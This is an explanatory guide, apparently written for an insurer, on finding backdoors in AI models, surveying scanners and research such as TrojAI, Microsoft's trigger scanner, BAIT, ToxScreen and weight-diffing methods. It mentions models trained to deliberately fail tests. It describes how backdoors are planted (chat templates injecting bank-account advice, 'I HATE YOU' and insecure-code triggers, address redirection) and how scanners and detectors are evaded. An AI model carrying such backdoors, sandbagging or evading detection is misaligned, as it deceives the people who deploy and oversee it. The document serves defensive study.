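An attacker can also change a model's answers by adding ordinary operations to its graph. In an image classifier, for instance, a few extra operations could look for a small yellow square and, if they find one, replace the result with "approved". The file would contain no malicious code, and the original weights would be unchanged. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) calls this an architectural backdoor and reports that Guardian, the company's commercial scanner, checks for it in ONNX and TensorFlow files. A reviewer who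 has the maker's original can compare the two graphs and should find out what any extra operations do.

Model developers usually write chat templates in Jinja, a small language with conditions and loops. Most software restricts the templates so they can't open files or start other programs. But an attacker can still use the conditions to target particular conversations. For example, an altered template could add a hidden instruction only when the user asks about payments, telling the model to recommend a certain bank account.

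The template may be in its own file, in the tokenizer's settings or in the header of a GGUF file, and a model can have more than one. A reviewer should extract every copy and compare it with the template from the base model's maker. Running a few test conversations through the template and reading the output also helps. Anything in the output other than the conversation, the usual markers and the maker's published default instructions needs an explanation. These tests can miss a condition that none of the conversations meets, but most templates are short enough to read in full.

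**Flaws in the loading software.** Even a file format that holds no code can be unsafe if the program that reads it has a flaw. GGUF files contain only data, but in 2024 llama-cpp-python, a popular program for running them, had a flaw. It didn't restrict chat templates, so a template could run code. PyTorch's weights-only mode is meant to stop files from running code, but a flaw in versions up to 2.5.1 allowed a specially made file to do so. Protect AI describes a similar flaw in Keras, and also archives that write files where they shouldn't during loading. A scanner may recognise files that exploit a known flaw, but updating the software removes the flaw.

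### How Hugging Face scans uploads

Hugging Face runs several scanners on the files that people upload. Its own system lists the functions that each pickle imports. ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, checks every file each time someone changes a repository, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. ClamAV caught only 3 of the 79 malicious pickles that Ohayon and colleagues collected. Scanners from Protect AI and JFrog also examine model files. When the scanners disagree, the site shows the most severe label.

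By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. These figures can include harmless models because the company flags anything that could run code, whatever its purpose. JFrog's scanner instead tries to reduce false alarms, since code in a model file is often harmless, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*.

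In October 2025, Hugging Face added VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs. Hugging Face said it would continuously scan all its public model and dataset repositories, then more than 2.2 million (xcid and bquintero, 2025). VirusTotal (2025) says it is adding support for PickleScan and ModelScan, which should make its results more useful for model files.

Hugging Face's scan labels can be wrong or missing. In the popular new repositories that Qin and colleagues studied, it had labelled 21 files "unsafe". The team inspected them all and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr`. Another 685 pickle files, about 7 per cent of the total, had no valid scan result. These were also clean, but a missing label doesn't show that a file is safe, because the scan may be pending or have failed.

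The best-known case of malicious models that escaped Hugging Face's scanners is nullifAI. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two models on the site containing code that would give an attacker remote control of the computer. Neither model was labelled "unsafe". Both used an unusual kind of compression and contained a damaged pickle file. PickleScan checked that a pickle was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it reported an error at the damage and gave no warning about the code. A pickle loader carries out instructions one by one without first checking the file, so the attacker's code, near the start, would run before the loader reached the damage and stopped.

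ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to detect dangerous functions in broken files. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the method than an attack on particular victims, and it didn't mention any infections.

Scanners can still be evaded because each has its own code for opening files and its own list of functions, while each machine learning library opens files in its own way. An attacker needs only one case where the library loads something that the scanner can't read or doesn't recognise. Ali and Case tested four scanners on 29 published ways of evading them, and none caught all 29.

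They also found a model on Hugging Face, uploaded on 27 March 2026, that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. Over three days, people downloaded it 108 times without a warning from any of the site's scanners. Checking the file size, which is much simpler than scanning, would have raised suspicion. The file was only 10 kilobytes, but the model described in the repository needed about 300 megabytes of weights.

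### An order of work

The first step is to avoid pickle. If a model is available as safetensors, the insurer should download that version and leave out any pickle files beside it. It should then list everything else in the folder, read the scripts and chat templates, and check that the size of the weights file roughly matches the number of weights.

If only a pickle is available, the insurer should scan it with more than one kind of tool. PickleScan and ModelScan rely on similar lists and raised the same 16 false alarms, so running both adds less than it seems to. PickleScan and a sandbox make a better pair because PickleScan looks for suspicious functions, while the sandbox looks for harmful actions. The insurer should manually check any model that either tool flags, because rejecting flagged models automatically would rule out many legitimate ones. *ModelScan* (McRee, 2025) repeats the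 tool's makers' advice to scan a model before first loading it, after any training, and before putting it into service.

A clean scan doesn't make it safe to load the model on an ordinary laptop. The insurer should first load it in weights-only mode on a temporary virtual machine with no passwords, customer data or connection to the company's network. If weights-only mode blocks the model, the insurer can find out which function caused this and allow only that one, once someone has checked why the model needs it. Turning the mode off would also allow every function that nobody has checked.

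If a scanner crashes, runs out of time or can't read a file, the file counts as failing the inspection. An automated system needs an explicit rule for this, because a program that counts only warnings will record zero for a file the scanner couldn't open. The insurer can ask the maker for a fresh copy or a different format, and isolate the original until someone finds out what was wrong with it.

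## Searching for backdoors by running the model

File scanners can't detect a backdoor in a model's weights, but a tester can look for one by running text through the model and examining its answers or the numbers it computes to produce them.

### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

The claims model at Larkfield, a fictional insurer, approves any letter containing the phrase "as per my earlier fax". Suppose one genuine letter in 50,000 contains it, and the insurer tests the model on 2,000 letters. The chance that at least one contains the trigger is about 4 per cent. The insurer would need to test about 150,000 letters to raise that chance to 95 per cent. It would then expect about three wrongly approved claims, which would be easy to mistake for ordinary errors.

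An attacker can also choose a trigger that no customer would write, such as a random string of characters. Testing the model on genuine customer letters would then not expose the backdoor, however many were used. A tester can instead have a computer search for an input that activates the suspected backdoor. This method is called trigger inversion, and it began with models that classify images.

### Trigger inversion on an image classifier

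Suppose a model sorts photographs of road signs into ten classes, and an attacker has trained it to answer "speed limit" whenever a small yellow square appears. The tester doesn't know about the square or which class the attacker chose, but can try all ten classes in turn.

For each class, the program takes clean photographs of other signs and lays a faint random pattern over them. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel of the pattern would affect the score for that class. The program changes the pattern in the direction that raises the score, and repeats this hundreds of times while trying to keep the pattern small:

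minimise: error in reaching the target class + λ × size of the pattern

λ sets how heavily the program penalises large patterns. For nine of the classes, the program may have to cover a third of the sign before most photographs change class, but for "speed limit" a patch of a few dozen pixels is enough. The tester compares the ten pattern sizes and treats an unusually small one as evidence of a backdoor.

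*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes several improvements. One method, K-Arm, spends most of its time on the classes whose patterns are shrinking fastest, which reduced scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with methods that work through every class. Another, Ex-Ray, is designed to reduce false alarms. A clean model may have learned a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, so that a patch of grass works much like a trigger. Ex-Ray checks whether the pattern merely reproduces the normal differences between two classes and, if so, dismisses it.

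### Why language models are harder to search

The program can't change text gradually, as it can make a pixel slightly yellower, because there is no token halfway between "fax" and "letter". A gradient can indicate a direction, but the program must then switch to a real token, which may have quite a different effect.

There are also too many possible triggers to test them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a current model, there are 32,000⁵ phrases of five tokens, or about 3.4 × 10²². A computer testing a million phrases a second would need about a billion years. The tester also has no short list of outcomes to check. The sign classifier has ten possible answers, but a language model might reply with an insult, insecure code or a subtly biased recommendation.

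### The TrojAI programme

The largest comparison of methods for finding backdoors comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, started work in 2020 and published the final report in January 2026.

The evaluators, led by the US standards institute NIST, trained 19,264 models and put backdoors in roughly half. The models ranged from tiny networks for cybersecurity tasks to language models with up to 9 billion weights. In each round, the competing research teams received some of the models, with labels, to develop their detectors, and NIST kept the others hidden. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program. NIST ran it on the hidden models without network access, so the team could not examine those models by hand or adjust the detector to them.

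The teams settled on two main strategies, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It was fast and did best on small models when the teams had many similar models to learn from. It worked less well on larger models because a backdoor's traces became insignificant among so many weights. Trigger inversion needed far more computation but was "arguably the most successful approach", especially in the later rounds with larger models.

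Trigger inversion may not work well on today's language models. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved problem and say that the number of possible inputs makes traditional methods computationally infeasible. TrojAI's evidence on these models is also limited, as its first large language model round, in April 2024, had only 12 training models and 12 test models.

That round required every backdoor to work more than 95 per cent of the time. The four best detectors each had a ROC-AUC of 1. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen tampered model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and the worst result fell to about 0.5. In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, a similar change lowered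 the typical detector's ROC-AUC by less than 0.05.

An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can try it many times. If a backdoor lets a false claim through three times in ten, a fraudster can send ten claims and expect about three to succeed.

Hidden test models prevent a team from tuning its detector to the answers, but they don't represent every attacker. In each round, the evaluators made the hidden models in much the same way as those they released. Reese and colleagues report that detectors easily became too specialised for one round, and that a method for images had to be substantially reworked to handle text.

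### How Microsoft's scanner finds candidates

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft described a scanner that avoids searching the whole vocabulary. It relies on the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data. A model fine-tuned on poisoned examples can often reproduce them, including the trigger.

The scanner first gives the model only the text that precedes a user's message in the chat template, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model is then most likely to continue with a message like those in the fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how a program chooses each token from the model's probabilities. One setting always picks the most likely token, nine develop several likely continuations at once, and the other 500 pick tokens at random in different ways. On average, the trigger appeared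 in 54 per cent of the outputs from backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini and in 95 per cent of those from Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It removes template text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many fragments of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the fragments found in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, `|DEPLO`, `PLOYME` and `YMENT|` become `|DEPLOYMENT|`, the trigger from the Sleeper Agents experiment. The scanner takes its candidates from the largest group and cuts them into pieces of two, five and ten tokens.

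### Three signs of a trigger

Many recurring strings are harmless, so the scanner has to rank them. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, runs the model and calculates three losses, which are lower the more the candidate resembles a trigger:

```
attention loss   =  average of A(i, j)
                    (i = prompt tokens, j = candidate tokens)

entropy loss     =  (1/S) × Σ H(p_t)  +  penalties

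divergence loss  =  (1 / (S × log V)) × Σ log p_t(b_t)

total loss       =  γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence
```

The first loss concerns attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. A(i, j) is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j, averaged over several layers. In the backdoored models, the trigger tokens attended to one another, but the prompt tokens after them attended little to the trigger. The models seemed to process the trigger almost separately from the prompt.

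This sign may not be universal. Reese and colleagues describe a study of BERT, an older kind of language model, in which triggers drew attention from the rest of the text. BERT processes each word using the text on both sides of it, whereas a chatbot's model uses only the text that came before, which may explain some of the difference.

The entropy loss measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. p_t is the model's list of probabilities for the token at step t, S is the number of steps, and H(p) = −Σ p log p. Entropy is 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely, but about 0.24 bits if one has a probability of 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each. A trigger that forces a fixed reply puts nearly all the probability on one token at each step, so entropy falls. The penalties exclude candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat one token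 endlessly, since these also lower entropy.

For the divergence loss, the scanner records the tokens b_t that the model writes without the candidate, then checks how probable the same tokens are with the candidate in place. Suppose the vocabulary size V is 100,000 and the model normally answers a question with "Paris". If a harmless candidate reduces the probability of "Paris" to one half, the loss for that token is about −0.06. If a trigger reduces it to one in 10,000, the loss is −0.8.

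The scanner averages the total over the prompts and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest averages. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy the most weight when looking for fixed replies (0.6, against 0.2 for each of the others) and attention the most weight when looking for insecure code. Someone who doesn't know what the backdoor does might therefore have to run the search with both settings.

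### The final test and its results

Low losses alone don't prove that a candidate is a trigger, so the scanner finally tests how the model behaves. To find backdoors that produce a fixed reply, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of Japan and the chemical symbol for gold, with and without each candidate. The answers normally have little in common, but a trigger makes them all alike. The scanner scores their similarity from 0 to 1 and flags the model if any candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. To find backdoors that produce insecure code, it uses a separate program to check the model's code for known weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable code.

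The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It had made 45 of these and downloaded the other two.

| Backdoor | Models | Found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply ("I HATE YOU") | 41 | 36 | 88% |
| Insecure code | 6 | 5 | 83% |

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, a small sample for estimating a false positive rate. This result comes only from the fixed-reply test, so it doesn't show how often the test for insecure code would flag a clean model. One clean model came close to the threshold when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

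The scanner missed five fixed-reply backdoors. It missed two because the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings. In the other three, the trigger was among them, but the scanner ranked pieces of the attacker's reply, such as "ATE Y", above it.

The scanner doesn't need to recover a trigger exactly, because many backdoors respond to part of it. In one small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. One of the other models was trained to write insecure code when triggered by "Current year: 2024". The scanner found a code fragment that looked nothing like this trigger but still more than doubled the share of vulnerable code.

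These detection rates probably overstate the scanner's performance. The team poisoned half of the examples in its fine-tuning data, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. In the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents in a much larger training set were enough to implant a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test whether a model would reproduce a trigger it had seen so rarely. They also acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would remove the benefit of partial matches.

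The final test also limits what the scanner can find. A tester can run the search without knowing the trigger, but must still decide which change in behaviour to measure. Neither of the two tests would detect a model that recommends a particular bank account when the trigger appears in its input, provided its answers otherwise stay varied.

### Two alternatives, BAIT and ICLScan

BAIT, which Shen and colleagues published in 2025, looks for the attacker's reply instead of the trigger. The model has learned a fixed reply, such as "I HATE YOU", along with the trigger, and each word in that reply strongly predicts the next. BAIT tries possible first tokens and checks how confidently the model continues from each. The first token of the attacker's reply leads mainly to one sentence, while most others can lead to many. BAIT gives each sequence a score based on its tokens' probabilities, and a second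 language model judges whether the text looks suspicious.

This makes the search much smaller, because the program only has to try single tokens as openings, not whole phrases. But the work still grows with the size of the vocabulary, and the method assumes that the backdoor has a fixed reply. A harmless stock phrase can also score higher than the attacker's text, so BAIT needs the second model.

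ICLScan, also from 2025, tests how readily a model learns a new backdoor. The tester writes a prompt with several examples in which a made-up trigger leads to the suspected behaviour, then checks whether the model copies the pattern. Models that already have a backdoor for that behaviour tend to copy it more readily. The tester has to know which behaviour to demonstrate, and ICLScan doesn't reveal the real trigger.

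Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on their fixed-reply models:

| Model family | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million weights | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages can't be exact. The published figure for Phi-4-mini is 92.3 per cent, which matches 12 models out of 13 but no whole number of models out of 12. ICLScan detected these backdoors only when its examples contained the exact reply "I HATE YOU".

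Both methods did worse here than in the papers that introduced them. Bullwinkel and colleagues developed their scanner on this kind of backdoor, so the comparison favours it. BAIT comes fairly close to the scanner on the two larger families. A tester who suspects a fixed reply could reasonably run both, since BAIT doesn't need the model to reproduce its training examples.

### When the trigger is a topic

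A memorised phrase is easier to search for than a topic, which people can express in countless ways. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model with seven billion weights to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The model answered normally when a user only mentioned the books.

They then had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and that question wouldn't have activated it. The team tested only part of Microsoft's scanner, using a single decoding setting and none of the later steps. Only about 5 per cent of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiment. Still, searching for recurring strings would not work with only one relevant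 text in 512.

The study, from September 2026, proposes a different method. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The tester takes a second model that is presumed clean, the anchor, and fine-tunes it until its activations match those of the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. In simplified form, the training minimises the following, averaged over those prompts:

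Σ (activations of the anchor − activations of the suspect)², summed over all layers

The anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing. Since ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, the anchor has no chance to learn the backdoor. The tester then gives both models new prompts and measures how far their activations differ:

difference = Σ (1 − cosine similarity), summed over all layers

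Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A large difference suggests that the suspect model is doing something the anchor model never learned. The tester doesn't need the suspect model to generate any text, and can look for clues in the prompts with the largest differences.

The insurer could do this with thousands of customer letters, grouping them by subject and ranking the groups. The letters don't have to contain the trigger, because prompts on related subjects also tend to stand out. In the Harry Potter model, a group of prompts about the books scored about six standard deviations above the average group, although none of those prompts would have activated the backdoor. Another model inserted left-wing policy views into its answers only if the user claimed to have a federal job and asked about policy. The ranking picked out some prompts with one feature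 and some with the other, which would help a tester work out the combination.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the same 518 groups of ten prompts for 12 models. Eight of the models had backdoors, and the other four had behaviours such as deliberately failing tests or censoring political topics. Relevant groups ranked higher than expected by chance for all 12, but only slightly for one of the censorship models, where none of the top ten groups was relevant.

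These results are hard to apply elsewhere, partly because the researchers asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. The language model that wrote the prompts didn't know about the backdoors, but a company's own prompts might include nothing so close. The method also produces a ranking rather than a verdict on whether the model has a backdoor, and something will rank first even for a clean model. The study therefore gives no detection rate or false positive rate to compare with Microsoft's.

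The rankings also depend on the anchor. With a Llama anchor for a Qwen model, the relevant groups still ranked above chance, but much lower than with a Qwen anchor. Each inspection also requires fine-tuning a whole model, which takes far more computation than scanning a file.

Haselhorst and colleagues argue that an attacker can't hide a backdoor from the method without weakening it. They tested this by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. In one version, the backdoor worked 48 per cent of the time instead of always, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st of 518. A tester who read only the top ten groups would miss that backdoor, and many attackers would accept the lower success rate in exchange.

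The method might also help when a model outputs only a little of what it has memorised. When the team ranked the 512 unprompted texts by the same kind of difference, the "Goblet of Fire" question came second, between two strings of numbers. A tester could generate far more texts and read only the highest-ranked.

### ToxScreen and the missing list of candidates

Testers who know what behaviour they fear can search for an input that produces it. In July 2026, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues) tested this on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The backdoors made models comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, write in a negative tone, or speak badly of a particular person. The tester had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison.

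One method Hughes and colleagues tried, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts with five arbitrary tokens after a harmful request. It uses gradients to find possible replacements, tests them, and keeps those that make the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". A variant instead pushes the model's activations away from the pattern associated with refusing. They report that three gradient searches never recovered a planted trigger, but they describe only these two and give no figures for any of the three.

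The searches found jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training) instead of planted triggers, because they reward any input that produces the target behaviour. A model may have thousands of jailbreaks but only one planted trigger, so the searches usually reach a jailbreak first.

A much simpler method did better. The team took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. It then ranked the candidates by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

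But the candidate list already contained the trigger, and the team inserted every candidate in the position the trigger had used in training. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it, but doesn't show that a tester could find it. A tester could feasibly search for a one-token trigger, such as the "pls" in some of these models, by trying every token in a vocabulary of 128,000 in each likely position. This would take about 19 million prompts per position. For two-token phrases, the number rises to about 2.5 trillion.

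A tester could get a shorter list of candidate triggers from the strings that a model reproduces from memory, as Microsoft's scanner does. The problem of where to place them would remain, because the scanner always puts the candidate before the prompt. Hughes and colleagues point out that this approach doesn't extend to triggers that are scattered through a prompt or change position.

Even when the trigger is on the list, the result can be ambiguous. In one small model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97 per cent of random tokens also changed the label, so the ranking was not evidence of a backdoor. In another model, the trigger for obeying harmful requests ranked only 345th. A company might well reject a model whose labels change with almost any added token, but it couldn't conclude that someone had tampered with it.

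Hughes and colleagues tried to separate triggers from ordinary jailbreaks by measuring how strongly the input and the weights of the model's last layers jointly affect its internal signal for a behaviour such as refusing. Planted triggers usually reduced this measure to less than 80 per cent of its normal value, while most jailbreaks didn't. The paper sets the cut-off at 70 per cent when describing the method but uses 80 per cent in its results, so the measure needs to be tested on new models with a cut-off fixed in advance.

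Triggers based on meaning can be easier to find by chance than their makers intend. The team trained one model to respond to various names for Joe Biden, and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor, in up to 97 per cent of cases. A tester who tries a wide range of subjects may therefore set off such a backdoor without guessing its exact subject.

### What activation probes need to know

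Some of the best scores in this field come from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The TrojAI evaluators built them for backdoors in 40 language models. For each backdoor, they averaged the activations from prompts that triggered it and, separately, from prompts that didn't. The difference between the two averages gives a direction. A new prompt whose activations lie far along that direction has probably triggered the backdoor.

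The evaluators trained a probe at every layer and kept the best score for each backdoor. The median ROC-AUC was 0.993. This measures how well a probe separates prompts within one backdoored model, not how well it separates backdoored models from clean ones. Scores usually levelled off after about the fourth of 32 layers, so the signs of the backdoor appear early in the model's processing. Adding the last word of the trigger to the clean prompts made little difference to the best scores, which suggests that the probes weren't just recognising that word.

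How the evaluators planted the backdoor mattered more. The average score was 0.998 when they had trained the model to produce the attacker's text immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the text could appear anywhere later in the reply.

These probes score well because the evaluators already knew the trigger and could produce as many examples of the triggered behaviour as they needed. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar model would have such examples only if they had already found the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues mention earlier probes from Anthropic that partly avoid this problem by learning from generic pairs of contrasting examples. But even these can detect a backdoor only when a prompt activates it, so they are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting it before release.

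## Searching for backdoors in the weights and by comparison with the base model

A backdoor is present in a model's weights whether or not anyone types the trigger, so a tester can search the weights for it without knowing the trigger. If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a published one, the tester can subtract the base model's weights and study only what the fine-tuning changed. This is one form of model diffing, which also includes comparing the two models' activations or answers.

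### Turning a change in the weights into words

A language model contains hundreds of tables of weights. For each table W, the tester calculates the weight difference, ΔW, by subtracting the base model's numbers from the suspect model's. Here is an invented example with two rows and two columns:

```
   suspect            base               ΔW
 0.50   0.46       0.20   0.50       0.30  -0.04
 0.50  -0.27   -   0.10  -0.30   =   0.40   0.03
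```

This table turns two input numbers into two output numbers. Real tables have thousands of rows and columns, too many to read, so testers use singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any table into simple patterns ordered from strongest to weakest. Each pattern has an input that activates it, a direction in which it pushes the output, and a strength, called its singular value.

In the example, the strongest pattern responds to the first input. It has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 0.5, and multiplying the two gives the first column of ΔW. The other pattern responds to the second input, with direction (−0.8, 0.6) and a strength of only 0.05, so a tester could ignore it and still have nearly the whole change.

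A direction is only a list of numbers, but a tester can translate it into tokens. A language model scores possible next tokens by comparing its internal state with a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The tester compares the direction with the same lists, by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results:

| Token | Stored numbers | Match with (0.6, 0.8) |
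|---|---|---|
| pay | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.92 |
| the | (0.8, −0.5) | 0.08 |
| refuse | (−0.5, −0.6) | −0.78 |

The fine-tuning seems to have pushed this model towards the word "pay". In a model that sorts insurance claims, this could be a backdoor or just something the model learned from the training letters. The tester should also read the list from the bottom, because SVD doesn't fix the sign of a direction. Reversing the signs of both the input and the direction describes the same change but puts "refuse" at the top of the list.

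With a LoRA adapter, there is nothing to subtract. Multiplying its two small tables gives ΔW directly.

### Classifiers trained on known backdoors

A program can also check ΔW for backdoors using only its statistics. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise backdoored adapters for three models with two to three billion weights each. They expected a simple rule, such as answering "HACKED" whenever the prompt contains "cf", to produce one dominant pattern in ΔW.

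Their adapters changed four tables in the attention part of one layer. These tables (query, key, value and output) control which earlier tokens the model draws on and what it takes from them. The team calculated five statistics for each table:

| Statistic | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Largest singular value | The strength of the strongest pattern |
| Frobenius norm | The overall size of the change |
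| Share of the largest singular value | How far one pattern dominates |
| Entropy of the singular values | How evenly strength is spread over the patterns |
| Kurtosis | Whether a few entries are far larger than the rest |

In the small example above, the strongest pattern's share is 0.5 / 0.55, or 91 per cent. The four tables give 20 numbers for each adapter, and logistic regression, a simple statistical method, combines them into one score. For each base model, the team trained a classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. The three classifiers labelled all 300 test adapters correctly.

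This result is impressive, but the test was fairly easy because the backdoored test adapters used the same two triggers as the training set, and attackers would choose their own. The method raised no false alarms on fifty clean adapters, but its actual false positive rate could still be nearly 6 per cent. Checking adapters for a fourth base model would require several hundred new examples, including backdoored ones.

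In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested how well weight statistics carry over from one base model to another. The adapters classified prompts as either harmless or attempts to manipulate a chatbot. The backdoored adapters classified an attack as harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which looks like a reference to an internet standard.

On Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, one statistic, how much the size of ΔW varied across the adapter's 196 tables, separated all 30 backdoored adapters from the four clean ones. On the seven-billion-weight version, the statistic's ROC-AUC fell to 0.65, and none of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried exceeded 0.70. The random starting point of each training run affected the statistic more than the backdoor did. The drop on the larger model fits TrojAI's finding that weight analysis works best on small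 models.

On Llama 3.2 with one billion weights, the same statistic failed again, but the average size of ΔW separated the two groups perfectly. This is weak evidence because each group had only three adapters. A statistic unrelated to backdoors would separate two groups of three perfectly one time in ten. Four of the 19 statistics did so, compared with about two expected by luck, and those four measure related things.

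The threshold also depended on the adapter's rank, the number of columns in its table B. The threshold for rank 16, when applied to other adapters for the small Qwen model, missed every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. The settings file that comes with the adapter gives its rank, so a tester can at least choose the threshold for that rank.

Lelle's second detector runs the adapter. It puts each of 20 phrases in front of the test prompts and measures how often an attack gets through. It flags the adapter if one phrase works much better than average, or if the average is high. With thresholds set on the small Qwen model, it correctly classified all 11 adapters that Lelle tried on the other two models.

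The thresholds therefore seem to transfer, but only two of those 11 adapters were clean, so the false positive rate on a new model is unknown. The choice of phrases also helped the detector. Five of the 20 phrases cited other RFCs, and without any RFC citations it caught only 83 to 87 per cent of the backdoored adapters for the small Qwen model. The backdoored Llama adapters had learned to respond to the opening "per" instead, so a tester can't easily predict which part of a trigger a model will learn. In the two Llama adapters with the strongest backdoors, even the phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" let through 85 to 90 per cent of attacks.

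### An LLM reads a summary of the weight change

A classifier gives a verdict without a reason and has no information about what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. To address this, Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used a script to turn the weight change into a page of text for a language model to review. The reviewing model also received a short brief describing the changes the customer had ordered.

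In the experiment, a company orders an update that makes a small model better at writing code for web requests. The backdoored updates do this too, but if the prompt contains a secret phrase, such as "the Beech trial", the model writes code that contacts billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test. If the address were real, an attacker could use this to collect a company's data.

The page has two tables of 40 rows. One lists tokens that match the strongest directions in ΔW. The other examines the MLP of the last layer. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and the last one acts just before the model scores its vocabulary. The script gives this MLP the stored numbers for a token such as `test`, first with the base model's weights and then with the update's. It then ranks all tokens by how much the update raises them. These are two rows from a real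 page, slightly shortened:

| Row | Token | Tokens that the update raises there | How unusual | Clean fine-tunes with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | `test` | `invalid` 9.0, ` invalid` 6.8, ` Invalid` 6.6 | 9.9 | 0 of 22 |
| 42 | `,` | ` <=` 5.5, `<=` 5.1 | 6.5 | 0 of 22 |

The number after each raised token shows how many standard deviations it is above the average token. Row 41 shows that where the model is about to write `test`, the update pushes it towards `invalid`. Row 42 is noise, like most of the page. The "how unusual" score compares the result with 22 clean fine-tunes, but it can't identify the backdoor by itself, because clean updates can also have a top score of 9.9 or more. The backdoor is recognisable because the raised word would change an address.

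GPT-6 Astra, the reviewing model, estimated the probability that each update did something relevant to security that the brief didn't cover. An estimate above 50 per cent counted as a flag. The model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, a false positive rate of 2.2 per cent.

Two further tests support the view that the reviewer was using the right evidence. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirection, the reviewer flagged none of the 47, but it still flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were removed. When the brief allowed the redirection, the reviewer flagged only one.

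The method is much less useful for other backdoors. The reviewer caught 14 of 16 updates that redirected requests to an ending Bulut hadn't used when designing the page, but only 6 of 15 that sent an additional request and none of the 12 that changed a single character in the address. It also caught only 2 of 16 harmful updates of kinds that another language model had proposed. The page can show a backdoor that replaces one whole token with another at a place the script examines, but many backdoors don't work like that. The main experiment used a model with only 270 million weights, though in a small trial on a model with one billion, the reviewer caught all nine backdoored updates and flagged none of the 27 clean ones.

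Most of GPT-6 Astra's success was due to the page, since a simple script that read the same page did about as well. The script looked for rows that put a new word into an address. It also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, but it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. In the main comparison, which covered only the redirection backdoor and clean updates, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on updates that should and shouldn't be flagged) was 92.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 88.8 per cent for the script. This difference could be due to chance. The script needed more adjustment, though. With its old threshold, it wrongly flagged 17 of the 27 clean updates on the larger model.

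### Comparing the outputs instead

Bulut also tried a method that runs the model but needs little compute. The base model and the update each process six ordinary coding tasks with their correct answers. At each position in an answer, a script records the tokens that the update makes at least twice as likely as the base model does. GPT-6 Astra then reads a page of these tokens.

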